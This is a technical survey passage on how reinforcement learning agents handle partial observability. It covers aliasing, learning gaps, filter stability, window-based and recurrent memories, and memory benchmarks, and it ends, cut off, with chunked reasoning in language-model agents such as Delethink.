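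How much an agent loses by forgetting the cue depends on the rewards. In the benchmark, the right turn gives a reward of 4 and the wrong one gives −0.1, so forgetting the cue reduces the average reward at the junction from 4 to 1.95. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the right turn gives 1 and the wrong one gives −1, so guessing gives an average reward of 0. Multiplying the rewards by a thousand would multiply the lost reward by a thousand without changing the forecaster's loss.

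A decision maker can also ignore information that would greatly improve predictions. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculated how many bits an agent must remember to copy an expert. In the corridor, the agent doesn't need the cue to choose its next step, because walking forward is right in both cases, but it must remember one bit until it reaches the junction. In another task, a robot arm handled an object whose hidden mass took one of up to 512 values. The mass affected how the arm moved, and so what the agent would observe, but never what the expert did. Copying the expert therefore requires none of the up to 9 bits needed to identify the mass. The agents Li and colleagues trained kept at most 0.04 bits about the mass and succeeded in 91% to 99% of attempts.

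An agent that can look at the cue again may make up for poor memory by acting differently. *More Than Irrational* (2025) trained simulated agents in a version of the maze that allowed this. Agents with a 40% chance of losing their memory learned to look for longer, and those with a 70% chance learned to go back and check. Agents with no memory guessed without looking, since they could not have used what they saw.

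### States that look alike

Aliasing occurs when different underlying states produce the same observation. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan's *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994) shows how much it can hurt an agent's performance even with two states. The states are like two rooms that look identical. From either room, action A leads to the first room and action B leads to the second. The agent receives a reward of $R$ for changing rooms and $-R$ for staying put.

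An agent that could see which room it was in would change rooms at every step. A memoryless policy receives the same observation every time, so if it is deterministic, it always chooses the same action. It changes rooms at most once and then pays $R$ forever. With $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the returns are:

| Policy | Worse starting room | Better starting room |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same action | −10 | −8 |
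| Toss a coin at each step | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate between A and B | 8 | 10 |
| See the room and always change | 10 | 10 |

Tossing a coin helps because the agent no longer repeats the same mistake forever. In an MDP, randomizing never improves on the best deterministic policy, but here it turns a loss of 8 into a result of zero. An agent that sees the room would earn 10.

Singh and colleagues call these gaps arbitrarily large because they all grow with $R$. That is partly a matter of units, since the best possible return also grows with $R$. The coin toss loses 100% of that return and the best deterministic memoryless policy loses 180%, whatever the value of $R$.

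Alternating does nearly as well as seeing the room, but the agent needs one bit of memory to record its last action or whether the step count is odd or even. Keeping track of time can help in other tasks too. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan built an environment in which the correct action changes along a path and a mistake sends the agent back to the start. The best deterministic memoryless policy has a return of 4.02, compared with 10 for an agent that uses its history. Letting the policy vary over a repeating cycle of three steps raises the return to 7.48, and a cycle of nine raises it to 9.61. A longer cycle is not always better, since a cycle of four gives only 6.18.

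It is less clear how often randomizing helps in practice. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) notes that several studies found randomized memoryless policies better than deterministic ones, but that later experiments give reason to doubt how general this is. It also cites a proof that deterministic policies using a long enough finite history can come arbitrarily close to the best deterministic policy for a POMDP.

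Aliasing also makes it harder to say which policy is best. In an MDP, a single policy is optimal from every state. Singh and colleagues give an example in which making one action more likely after an ambiguous observation raises the value of one earlier observation and lowers that of another, so no memoryless policy is best for both. They recommend judging policies by average reward per step, which does not depend on the starting state in the processes they study.

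Aliasing also affects what standard learning algorithms learn. After each step, TD(0), the simplest form of temporal-difference learning, moves its estimate of an observation's value towards the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the estimate for the next observation. This is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy with observations in place of states. Suppose two observations both lead to the same ambiguous observation with no immediate reward, but the first is always followed by a reward of 2 one step later and the second is not. TD(0) gives them the same value because the immediate reward and next observation are the same for both.

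Looking further ahead reduces this error. Singh and colleagues note that TD(λ), which averages predictions over several steps, gives the first observation a higher value. In tasks that end at a goal, averaging the complete returns gives the correct values. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case. It also reports that Sarsa(λ), a related method with a longer lookahead, often performs very well.

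Another common algorithm, Q-learning, estimates the value of each action in each state. In an MDP, its final estimates do not depend on how the agent behaves while learning, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. Under aliasing, the estimates do depend on the agent's behavior, because that behavior changes how often each hidden state produces a given observation.

### When learning misses a good memoryless policy

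In the two rooms and the corridor, no memoryless policy does well. Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, analysed a control problem in which a good one exists but a standard learning method moves away from it. The agent tries to keep a quantity $v$ near zero by applying a push $u$, while a hidden quantity $z$ also pushes $v$. With Gözel's default settings,

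$$\frac{dv}{dt}=z+u,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=-z-0.3\,v+\text{noise}.$$

The agent measures $v$ every 0.05 units of time, and the cost per unit of time is $v^2+u^2$. The hidden push fades over about one unit of time. Eliminating the push from the equations would leave a memory kernel, as in the earlier two-variable example.

The memoryless policies here are $u=-kv$, where the gain $k$ sets how hard the agent pushes back. Because the problem is so simple, Gözel could calculate the costs exactly:

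| Controller | Gain $k$ | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal, estimating $z$ from the past | – | 0.1989 |
| Best memoryless policy | 1.65 | 0.2196 |
| Policy where learning comes to rest | 24.79 | 0.2964 |

The best memoryless policy costs 10.4% more than the ideal controller, a difference Gözel calls the policy-class gap. The policy that learning settles on costs 35% more than the best memoryless one, and this difference is the learning gap. The learning gap accounts for about four fifths of the total excess over the ideal cost.

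The learner is an actor-critic method. The critic estimates future cost from the current $v$, and the actor adjusts $k$ to reduce that estimate. The critic uses TD(0) to fit a constant plus multiples of $v$ and $v^2$. True future cost is also quadratic, so the error comes from treating $v$ as a Markov state rather than from the form of the critic's formula.

When $v$ is large, $z$ is usually pushing in the same direction, because that push is often what made $v$ large. At the best gain, the push cancels nearly all of the agent's control on average, so $v$ hardly shrinks over one step of 0.05. TD(0) extrapolates from these single steps as though $v$ would stay large for a long time, but the hidden push fades and the control brings $v$ back towards zero. The critic therefore greatly overestimates the future cost of a large $v$, which makes its coefficient on $v^2$ (the curvature) too large.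 Gözel calculates a curvature of 16.7 and gives the true value as 1.11.

That comparison somewhat exaggerates the error. The figure of 1.11 comes from an approximation in which the control alone determines how fast $v$ shrinks. Solving the same equations with the usual push from $z$ included gives about 3.1, so the critic's curvature is roughly five times too large rather than fifteen. The error is still large enough to move the actor away from the best gain. The actor's average update roughly compares $k$, which measures the extra penalty for pushing harder, with the curvature, which measures the expected benefit. At the best gain these are 1.65 and 16.7, so the actor increases the gain.

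The curvature then grows with the gain, and the two balance only at 24.79. At that point the agent cancels the hidden push almost as soon as the push acts. This keeps $v$ very close to zero, but nearly all the cost is now control effort, which approaches the average square of $z$, or 0.30. If the critic instead takes both $v$ and $z$ as inputs, its updates do not move the gain away from its best value.

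### Looking further ahead

The remedy here is the one Singh and colleagues' example suggests. The parameter λ controls how long the learner adds up actual costs before relying on the critic's estimate for the rest. If this lookahead is long enough for the hidden push to fade, the summed costs reflect the return of $v$ to zero. Gözel calculated where learning converges for different values of λ and trained neural networks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic algorithm. Some networks received only the latest value of $v$, and others received the last 32.

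| λ | Lookahead (units of time) | Calculated cost | Excess over best memoryless | PPO, latest value | PPO, last 32 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.2964 | 35% | – | – |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.2921 | 33% | 0.3175 | 0.3165 |
| 0.984 | 2.7 | 0.2699 | 23% | – | – |
| 0.99 | 4.0 | 0.2229 | 1.5% | 0.2338 | 0.2265 |
| 0.999 | 14 | 0.2198 | 0.1% | – | – |

The PPO columns give the median of five runs. Changing λ from 0.9 to 0.99 reduced the cost by more than a quarter, while providing 32 values instead of one made almost no difference. The 32 values cover 1.6 units of time and contain enough information to estimate $z$, but no network of either kind did better than the best memoryless policy. Gözel concludes that the networks did not use the memory available to them. This may be because the hidden push shows up only in the differences between successive values of $v$, which are about a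 tenth as large as the usual fluctuations in $v$.

No value of λ is safe in every environment, because the lookahead must be long relative to the duration of the hidden influence. In Gözel's calculations, the excess cost fell by half when the lookahead was 1.9 to 3.4 times that duration. At λ = 0.97, the excess is 29.6% with the default settings but 3.9% if the hidden influence fades twice as fast.

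Gözel also tested whether the failure at λ = 0.9 happened because the agents stopped exploring late in training. Before the runs, Gözel recorded a prediction that keeping exploration constant would preserve the good policy. The prediction failed in all five runs. In three of them, the gain rose and then fell to about zero, which the theory does not explain.

The exact results describe the learner's average update, and Gözel does not prove that learning ends up at the gain where that update is zero. Six simulated runs of the simple actor-critic learner started at the best gain and all moved away from it, but they had reached only 4.82 after 1.2 million steps. By the equations above, the cost at that gain is about 13% higher than at the best one. The full 35% increase applies at the resting gain, which these runs had not reached. The formula for the resting gain also assumes that the hidden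 push is Gaussian. With other distributions of the same variance and correlation over time, the gain ranged from 8.75 to 29.88, although the cost stayed within 7% of 0.30.

The evidence from neural networks comes from one family of environments and one implementation of one algorithm. The result for 32 values is the least certain. In an earlier implementation that Gözel wrote, agents with 32 values did reach the best memoryless cost at λ = 0.9, after 4 million steps instead of 10 million. The two programs initialised the networks, configured the optimizer and scaled the observations differently, and Gözel did not establish which of these differences mattered. The experiments did not include recurrent networks, which update a memory of their own at every step.

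## How much history a reinforcement learning agent needs

An agent that cannot compute a belief state often treats the last few observations and actions as the state. The resulting loss in performance depends on how long an old observation continues to affect the belief.

### Why old observations can stop mattering

The weather sensor from earlier reports rain on 90% of wet days and 20% of dry days. If one observer is certain that yesterday was wet and another is certain that it was dry, a report of rain today leads them to believe that today is wet with probabilities of 0.87 and 0.53, respectively. After a second daily report of rain, their probabilities that the current day is wet are 0.85 and 0.76, and after a third, 0.84 and 0.82. After any four reports, whether of rain or not, the two probabilities are within 0.01 of each other.

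Engineers call the rule that updates a belief a filter. Filter stability means that the difference between two initial beliefs fades, as it does in the example. It fades there because the weather changes quickly, so its state several days ago matters little today, and because the reports move both observers' beliefs towards the same answer.

An agent can use this by replacing its belief from $m$ steps ago with a fixed distribution, such as even odds, and updating that distribution with the observations and actions since. The resulting belief depends only on those observations and actions, and it is close to the belief based on the full history if the filter is stable.

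If the total variation distance between two beliefs is at most $d$, their expected rewards for any action differ by at most $d$ times the gap between the largest and smallest reward. Discounting keeps the sum of these errors over all future steps finite, so a policy based on the window loses little reward. The short-memory theorem gave no such bound on lost reward.

### How long the window must be

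Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, proved that the loss from using a window shrinks exponentially with its length when the filter is stable enough. Their condition uses the overlap between two rows of a probability table, which is the sum of the smaller entry in each column. For the weather chain, with rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8), the overlap is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. For the sensor it is 0.3. With more than two states, the smallest overlap between any two rows counts, and with several actions, the action with the least overlap. If $\delta_T$ is the overlap for transitions and $\delta_O$ the overlap for observations, each step multiplies the expected distance between the two beliefs by at most

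$$(1-\delta_T)(2-\delta_O).$$

For the weather this factor is 0.4 × 1.7 = 0.68, so 12 reports reduce the distance to 0.01. A factor of 1 or more gives no guarantee. The formula counts only the mixing of the hidden state as a reason earlier history stops mattering. A perfect sensor has an overlap of zero, which makes the factor larger, even though a single perfect reading makes all earlier history irrelevant.

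That result assumes a known model and holds only for some discount factors. Kara and Yüksel removed both restrictions in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (2021). They proved that Q-learning converges when its state is a window of observations and actions, provided the hidden state mixes while the agent explores. Under filter stability, the learned policy is near-optimal, and its error again shrinks exponentially as the window grows. Filter stability also makes Q-learning's estimates depend less on the agent's behavior during learning, because the window nearly determines the belief.

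Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, placed no condition on the transitions at all. They required only that different beliefs $b$ and $b'$ about the hidden state predict noticeably different observations:

$$\sum_o\big|P(o\mid b)-P(o\mid b')\big|\;\ge\;\omega\sum_s\big|b(s)-b'(s)\big|.$$

They call this condition observability. $\omega$ is 0.7 for the weather sensor and 0.5 for a sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise. Suppose one observer has the correct initial belief and another starts with equal probabilities for all $S$ hidden states. After $t$ steps, the expected sum of differences between their beliefs is at most $S(1-\omega^4)^t$. The second observer's equal starting probabilities matter because an observer who began certain of the wrong state would stay wrong forever in a world that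 never changed.

The window length that a near-optimal policy needs then grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and steps. With $A$ actions and $O$ observations there are about $(AO)^m$ windows of length $m$, so a planner can solve the problem in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the exponent in the running time grows with the logarithm of the problem's size instead of staying fixed. All known planning algorithms with good guarantees for general POMDPs take exponential time or need strong assumptions.

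A learning agent also has to estimate how windows follow one another. The method of Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, is to act at random, count what followed each window and action, and solve the Bellman equation on the resulting table. They assume that every hidden state can lead to every other in one step with probability at least $a$, and that every observation has probability at least $b$ in every state. Each step then multiplies the distance between two beliefs by at most $1-\rho$, where $\rho=Sab$. For rewards between −1 and 1, the loss due to the window is at most

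$$\frac{4(1-\rho)^{m-1}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With a fixed window length, halving the estimation error takes about four times as much data, the same as in a fully observed MDP. Earlier guarantees implied sixteen times as much. But the data required grows exponentially with the length of the window.

The table compares the three bounds for the weather sensor by giving the number of reports after which each guarantees an expected distance of at most 0.01 between beliefs. In the slow climate, wet changes to dry with probability 0.01, and dry changes to wet with the same probability.

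| Bound | Main requirement | Original climate | Slow climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kara and Yüksel | Hidden state mixes quickly | 12 | No guarantee |
| Golowich and colleagues | Observations distinguish beliefs | 17 | 17 |
| Jordan and Kamgarpour | Every transition and observation is possible | 113 | 2,301 |

Four reports are enough in the original climate, so all three bounds are loose. The figure of 17 also comes from an informal statement of the theorem, which omits constants that could make the guaranteed number larger.

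The bound is even looser in Jordan and Kamgarpour's own test. Their environment, Probe, has two hidden states that swap with probability 0.05, and an agent can use a step to probe which one it is in. Here $\rho$ is only 0.0025. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerated loss of 1 out of a maximum return of 10, their formula gives a window of 2,761 steps. In the simulations, windows of one to five steps were enough to learn useful policies, though the theorem guarantees nothing for windows that short, and each increase in length raised the best achievable return.

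### Tasks that violate the conditions

The corridor task violates all three conditions. The cue never changes, so the hidden state does not mix. The observations along the corridor are the same for both cues, so $\omega$ is zero.

The earlier two-coin example violates only the conditions on transitions. The coin never changes once chosen, but every toss gives evidence about which coin it is ($\omega = 0.8$). A few dozen recent tosses are therefore nearly as good as the full record, although no finite window is exactly sufficient.

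Many memory benchmarks resemble the corridor more than the coins. A key hidden in a dark room or a ship on a covered board stays where it is, and most observations reveal nothing about it. The theorems do not cover these tasks, and an agent needs to carry information for as long as the task lasts.

Besides forgetting the distant past, an agent can make planning manageable by guessing the hidden state from the current observation alone. In *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) assume that a decoder makes this guess and is right with at least some fixed probability in every state. If this probability is one half, the chance that ten guesses in a row are all wrong is below 0.1%. If the planner knew which guess was correct, it could compute the exact belief from that guess and the actions and observations since. It doesn't know, so it keeps a probability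 for each recent step at which the last correct guess might have occurred.

These probabilities can depend on the entire history, so the planner's state is a compact summary instead of a window. The difference matters in a corridor where the agent can see its position but not the cue. Each observation fits only two hidden states, so a random guess between them is right half the time. The planning theorem applies, even though no short window works. Dobson and colleagues also prove that observability implies decodability but not the reverse. Under a variant of observability based on squared differences, they give an example in which forgetting takes a number of steps proportional to the number of hidden states, which is too slow for the window argument.

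### From stacked frames to recurrent networks

Practice preceded this theory. The deep Q-network (DQN) of 2015, which learned to play Atari games from images, received the last four frames as a stack. A single frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving, so the stack supplies its velocity. Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories*, recount that a successor, DRQN, soon replaced the stack with a recurrent network that received one frame at a time. DRQN matched DQN's performance and did better when observations were incomplete.

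A recurrent network computes its new memory from its previous memory and the latest observation, much as a belief update does, but the network learns its update rule from rewards. Two common designs, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the simpler GRU (gated recurrent unit), use gates to control how much old content to keep at each step. The memory has a fixed size, but there is no fixed limit on how old its contents can be.

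A score on a memory task can be hard to interpret, because the task may not need memory, the agent's memory may lack the necessary information, or the agent may have the information and not use it. Comparing a memoryless agent with one that sees the full state helps show whether the task needs memory. Researchers can check whether the agent's memory contains the information by trying to decode it. To find out whether the agent uses the information, they have to change the memory and see whether the agent's behavior changes.

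POBAX, the suite of memory-improvable domains that includes the corridor task, tests the need for memory by comparing recurrent agents with a memoryless agent and with one that sees the full state. Bhethanabhotla and colleagues used seven of its tasks and lengthened the corridor from 10 steps to 75. In the other six, a rover judged rocks with a noisy sensor on two sizes of grid, a player searched for hidden ships, two simulated bodies moved without sensing their positions, and an agent played a survival game without seeing its inventory.

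They replaced the standard GRU with a network whose recurrent step rotates its memory without shrinking it, so old information does not simply fade. Their best agents earned up to two to three times the baselines' reward in the rover and survival tasks. The baselines included a GRU, which also has memory, so having a memory was not enough to earn all the reward that memory made possible.

### Memories that nobody trained

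A recurrent agent normally learns what to store. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) tested whether this learning is necessary by giving recurrent networks random weights and freezing them. The agent learned only to mix the networks' outputs, choose actions from them and, in tasks with images, process the images. Freezing reduced the number of trainable parameters by 47% to 70%.

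One of their two designs, the linear recurrent unit (LRU), shows why this can work. Its memory follows the rule

$$h_t=\Lambda h_{t-1}+Bx_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the input, $B$ is a fixed matrix and $\Lambda$ multiplies each component of the memory by its own fixed number of magnitude below 1. An input from $k$ steps ago is still present, multiplied by $\Lambda^k$. With a multiplier of 0.99, about 8% of it remains after 256 steps. The trained layers have to learn only how to read this faint trace.

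In the MemoryChain recall task, an agent sees a single bit, then a run of zeros, and must then name the bit. The researchers trained separate agents for each delay, with five runs per delay and ten test episodes per run. The frozen LRU named the bit correctly in every test episode at delays of up to 256 steps, and the trained LRU did so at up to 512. The frozen and trained GRUs both did so at up to 128.

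This task is about as easy as long recall can be, because the zeros neither overwrite the bit nor compete with it, so the network doesn't have to select what to keep. The other experiments were more varied. POPGym includes tasks such as repeating an earlier item or balancing a pole without seeing velocities. A set of MuJoCo robot simulations hid either positions or velocities. POPGym Arcade offers Atari-style games in fully and partially observable versions, with images of 128 by 128 pixels. Comparing the two versions can show how much hidden information affects performance, but the frozen-network experiments used only the partially observable versions of BattleShip, CountRecall, MineSweeper and Navigator.

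| Benchmark (average return) | Settings | Frozen LRU | Trained LRU | Frozen GRU | Trained GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPGym | 18 | 0.464 | 0.458 | 0.386 | 0.435 |
| MuJoCo | 7 | 791.8 | 831.9 | 772.9 | 842.8 |
| POPGym Arcade | 4 | 0.694 | 0.624 | 0.643 | 0.676 |

The frozen networks kept at least 89% of the trained networks' return in every comparison. The frozen LRU scored higher than the trained LRU on two benchmarks, though its lead on POPGym was tiny and the Arcade result comes from only five training runs per configuration. Learning to use the memory still mattered. Also freezing the layers that mix the recurrent outputs lowered the frozen LRU's POPGym score from 0.464 to 0.392 and the frozen GRU's from 0.386 to 0.341.

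These results do not establish that random memories are enough in general. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which frozen networks failed at counting and at accumulating evidence. Averages across tasks can also hide failures on individual ones. In Wang and colleagues' own robot experiments, the frozen GRU fell behind on the running cheetah task and the frozen LRU on the walker task. Still, the comparison weakens the common inference that a trained recurrent agent does well because training taught its recurrent weights what to remember.

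### Stacked frames against explicit beliefs

An agent can have all the relevant observations in its window and still fail to use them. Gözel's networks, for example, did no better with 32 past values than with one. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Gupta, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) provides more examples. It compares agents that used frame stacking with agents that received an explicit belief, represented by a set of weighted guesses about the hidden state. Nine encoders converted these guesses into inputs for the policy. All the agents learned with PPO, and the table gives their average success over five training runs.

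| Task | Frames stacked | Frame stacking | Best belief encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car–Flag | 160 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Ant Tag | 8 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Lantern Ant Tag | 8 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Hideout Ant Tag | 8 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Odd–Even | 30 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Beacon Sweep | 60 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Faint Beacon | 60 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Diffuse Beacon | 60 | 0.14 | 0.30 |

The low scores have different causes. In Ant Tag, a four-legged robot has up to 400 steps to catch a moving target that it can see only from nearby. Eight frames often contain no sighting of the target, so the agent lacks the information it needs.

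In Odd–Even, by contrast, the agent has to identify a hidden whole number from 1 to 50 using noisy observations that always have the same parity as the number. The frame-stacking agent was right only 26% of the time late in the episode, while agents whose belief encoders had first learned to predict the probability of each number reached 87%. A longer window could not have closed that gap, because the stack already covered the whole episode and so contained all the observations used to compute the belief.

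The beacon tasks are a poor test of frame stacking. The belief agents received the long-run distribution of radio signals from the first step, while the frame-stacking agents started with an empty history and had to collect signals one step at a time. In Hideout Ant Tag, most agents scored close to 0.74, the chance that the target starts in the nearer of two possible dens. Agents may have been able to earn most of the available reward by searching that den, with little need for history.

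A belief agent starts with information that a learner in an unknown environment would lack. In the Ant Tag tasks, for example, its filter has the target's movement rules built in. The comparison therefore measures the value of a good summary of the history, but does not show how an agent could learn to produce one.

### Keeping a memory and updating it

The ordinary corridor task tests only whether an agent can remember a cue. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* joins several corridors into an Endless T-Maze. A new cue at the start of each corridor makes the old one useless, so a memory that only preserves information will fail. The paper compares an LSTM, a transformer (GTrXL), two structured memories (FFM and SHM), and a memoryless network. An episode counted as a success only if the agent turned correctly at every junction.

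| Corridor length | Corridors | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always 5 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Random, up to 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Random, up to 5 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Random, up to 5 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The memoryless agent's results confirm that the task requires memory. FFM could replace old cues when every corridor had the same length, but not when the lengths varied. The LSTM could do so in both cases, which the researchers attribute to its learned forget gate. A recurrent network without gates succeeded in only a few of their further tests. A GRU did better, but adapted less well than the LSTM to new corridor lengths.

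Limited memory probably contributed little to the transformer's failure. With one corridor, its context covered the entire episode, including the cue, yet it did no better than guessing. The researchers suggest that rare rewards made its learning unstable. Its results were also erratic in a way that a memory limit can't easily explain. With corridors of length 5, it succeeded in 61% of episodes with ten corridors but only 4% with five.

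The same agents also played Color-Cubes, where they had to find a cube of a given colour on a grid while other cubes occasionally jumped elsewhere. With a single cube, the transformer and both structured memories succeeded every time, but the LSTM succeeded only 52% of the time. With three cubes and three successive targets, every agent scored zero, which doesn't show whether they were unable to update their memory or had some other difficulty learning the task. The ranking of memory designs in the Endless T-Maze therefore doesn't apply to all tasks.

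### Longer than the training task

An agent may also have to remember for longer than it did in training. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, trained agents on tasks of at most 500 steps and then ran some of them for 4,000 steps without further training. In Key-to-Door, the agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a hidden key and then a door, both of which stay in the same places. In MazeRunner, it must reach three goals in order in a maze with scrambled controls.

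The RSM agent is a transformer with a buffer of up to 32 recent steps and a fixed-size summary. When the buffer is full, the agent writes a new summary from the old summary and the buffer, then clears the buffer. The experiments compare RSM with a GRU, a transformer that keeps the full history, a transformer with a sliding window of 40 steps, and a version of RSM that resets its summary whenever the buffer fills.

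| Memory | Size after 4,000 steps | Doors, 500-step task | Doors, last 500 of 4,000 steps | Maze goals, last 500 of 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary and buffer (RSM) | 250 KB | 29.1 | 46.0 | 26.6 |
| GRU | 3 KB | 29.6 | 40.6 | 19.1 |
| Full history | 24.6 MB | 27.4 | 28.2 | 0.8 |
| Sliding window | 246 KB | 24.1 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| Buffer only | 250 KB | 2.0 | 2.9 | 19.2 |

Key-to-Door needs memory, since the agent with only a buffer found few doors. The sliding window did much better over 500 steps, although it was only slightly longer than the buffer. One reason may be that the buffer regularly becomes empty, while the window never does. The window also reaches further back than 40 records. Each of the transformer's three layers looks back that far, so information from up to 117 steps earlier can reach a decision through the records in between.

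In MazeRunner, the full-history agent did far worse over long runs than the agent with only a buffer. It may have declined because its history grew longer than any in its training. But clearing its memory at every new attempt did not prevent the decline, so the stored history alone does not explain it. The sliding-window agent also collapsed, even though it stored no more than before. The long runs did, however, take it to positions in the sequence that were absent from its training.

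RSM also had to update its memory when the hidden layout changed every 500 steps. In Key-to-Door, it reached an average of 9.4 doors per later layout, while the other memories averaged fewer than two. The result is still weak because RSM recovered in only about a third of the layouts.

Further experiments tested what information RSM's summary contained and whether the agent used it. In CountRecall, where the agent must report how many cards of a given type it has seen, a simple linear formula recovered the counts almost perfectly from the summary. This showed that the summary contained the information but not that the agent relied on it, so the researchers cleared the summary each time the buffer filled. Its benefit disappeared in all four tasks they used. Blocking the agent's access to an intact summary also removed the benefit in Key-to-Door and CountRecall. When the researchers replaced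 the summary with one from a different room, the agent tended to begin its next attempt by going to where the key had been in that other room.

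## Full history or compact state in language-model agents

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probabilities of the next token depend on everything in its context. Its output is therefore a Markov process if the state is the whole context, for the same reason that the full history always works as a state. Each new token $a_t$ joins the end of the state:

$$s_{t+1}=s_t\oplus a_t.$$

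Language-model agents usually work the same way. The model writes an action, such as a search or a command. Software carries it out and adds both the action and its result to the context before the model writes again.

This state grows with every step, and so do the computation and memory needed to use it. Attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to each other, compares each new token with all earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) reports that even for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the stored data for a million tokens would fill the memory of an entire H100, a GPU used in data centres.

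A fixed-size state would keep the computation per token constant, but it might omit information needed later. A full history can make learning harder, because two histories that lead to the same situation look different and the model has to learn that they call for the same action.

### Reasoning in chunks

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often at great length. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. The state in this training is usually the problem plus all the working so far. Aghajohari and colleagues' method, Delethink, limits this state.

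1. The model reads the problem and writes up to 8,000 tokens of reasoning.
2. If it has not finished, the software clears the context. It restores only the problem, the first 100 tokens of reasoning, which may contain a plan, and the last 4,000 tokens.
3. The model carries on from there for up to 4,000 more tokens.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model finishes or has written five chunks, which allows 24,000 tokens in all.
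5. If the final answer earns a reward, every chunk shares the credit, including any notes that a later chunk relied on.

The model writes the 4,000 tokens that are carried over, so it can repeat an intermediate result before the original drops out. Information can therefore survive any number of resets, as it can in a recurrent network. This differs from a fixed window on the past, which could never track the even process exactly.

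Aghajohari and colleagues trained R1-Distill 1.5B, a small open reasoning model, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, once with Delethink and once with an ordinary context of up to 24,000 tokens. The Delethink model scored higher on three mathematics competitions. It matched or slightly beat the ordinary model on graduate-level science questions and programming, which were not part of the training. An ordinary model limited to 8,000 tokens trailed Delethink by 5.5%, so the later chunks improved Delethink's results.

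The researchers tuned the training settings for the ordinary method and reused them for Delethink, so the tuning didn't favor Delethink. But they used one of the three competitions, AIME 2024, to choose which version of each model to test, so the other two provide better evidence.

The Delethink model also kept improving when it could write up to 128,000 tokens, while the ordinary models stopped improving at about the length they had trained on. This is probably because every Delethink chunk resembles the chunks in training, however long the whole trace is, whereas an ordinary context grows longer than any in the model's training. After 150 more training steps with a limit of 96,000 tokens, the Delethink model solved 49% of AIME 2024 problems, using 36,000 tokens on average.

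### What chunking saves

Chunking saves work because attention compares fewer pairs of tokens. A text of 24,000 tokens has about 288 million pairs, while five chunks of 8,000 have 160 million. For 96,000 tokens, chunking reduces the count from 4.6 billion to 0.74 billion. However, the model must process each carryover again after a reset, which nearly doubles the rest of its work on long traces.

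At the shorter length the two effects almost cancel, and a training step took 215 seconds with Delethink and 249 seconds with the ordinary method. For reasoning that averages about 95,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training would take 7 H100-months with Delethink and 27 without it. An H100-month is one H100 GPU running for a month. They based these estimates on the timing of single training steps at different lengths, and did not carry out the 27 H100-month run.

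### Crosswords and the size of the carryover

Some models can reason this way without special training. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, solved 161 questions on a graduate-level science test with chunks of 16,000 tokens and 159 with its full context. Qwen3 30B, from Alibaba, solved 138 both ways. These models must already restate much of what they need as they go. Both did worse with chunks of 8,000 tokens. In training experiments on the small model, chunks of 4,000 tokens did almost as well as chunks of 8,000, but chunks of 2,000, which carry over only 1,000 tokens, did worse throughout.

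Aghajohari and colleagues then looked for a task on which the method would fail, and chose crosswords because a solver has to remember every word already filled in. The two larger models did about as well with chunks as with their full context on 7-by-7 puzzles, but did worse with chunks on 14-by-14 puzzles.

The researchers' explanation is that the state of a large puzzle can exceed the carryover. But a 14-by-14 grid has only 196 squares, which should fit easily into thousands of tokens, and the puzzle itself reappears at every reset. The models had no training in this setting and no warning that their earlier answers would disappear, so they may have failed to copy the grid in time. Training them on crosswords would help distinguish these explanations, but training models of this size was beyond the researchers' computing budget.

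Aghajohari and colleagues conclude that reasoning can be Markovian, while finding facts in a long document cannot. Their evidence supports this for competition mathematics, where a solver can usually write down in a few lines what has been established so far, but it is weaker for tasks with many partial results that all stay relevant.

### Showing the model the current board

In Delethink, the model has to learn what its state should contain. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, instead supplied a known Markov state, the current board, in three puzzles: Sudoku, Sokoban (in which the player pushes boxes onto targets), and Futoshiki (a number grid with inequality signs between some squares).

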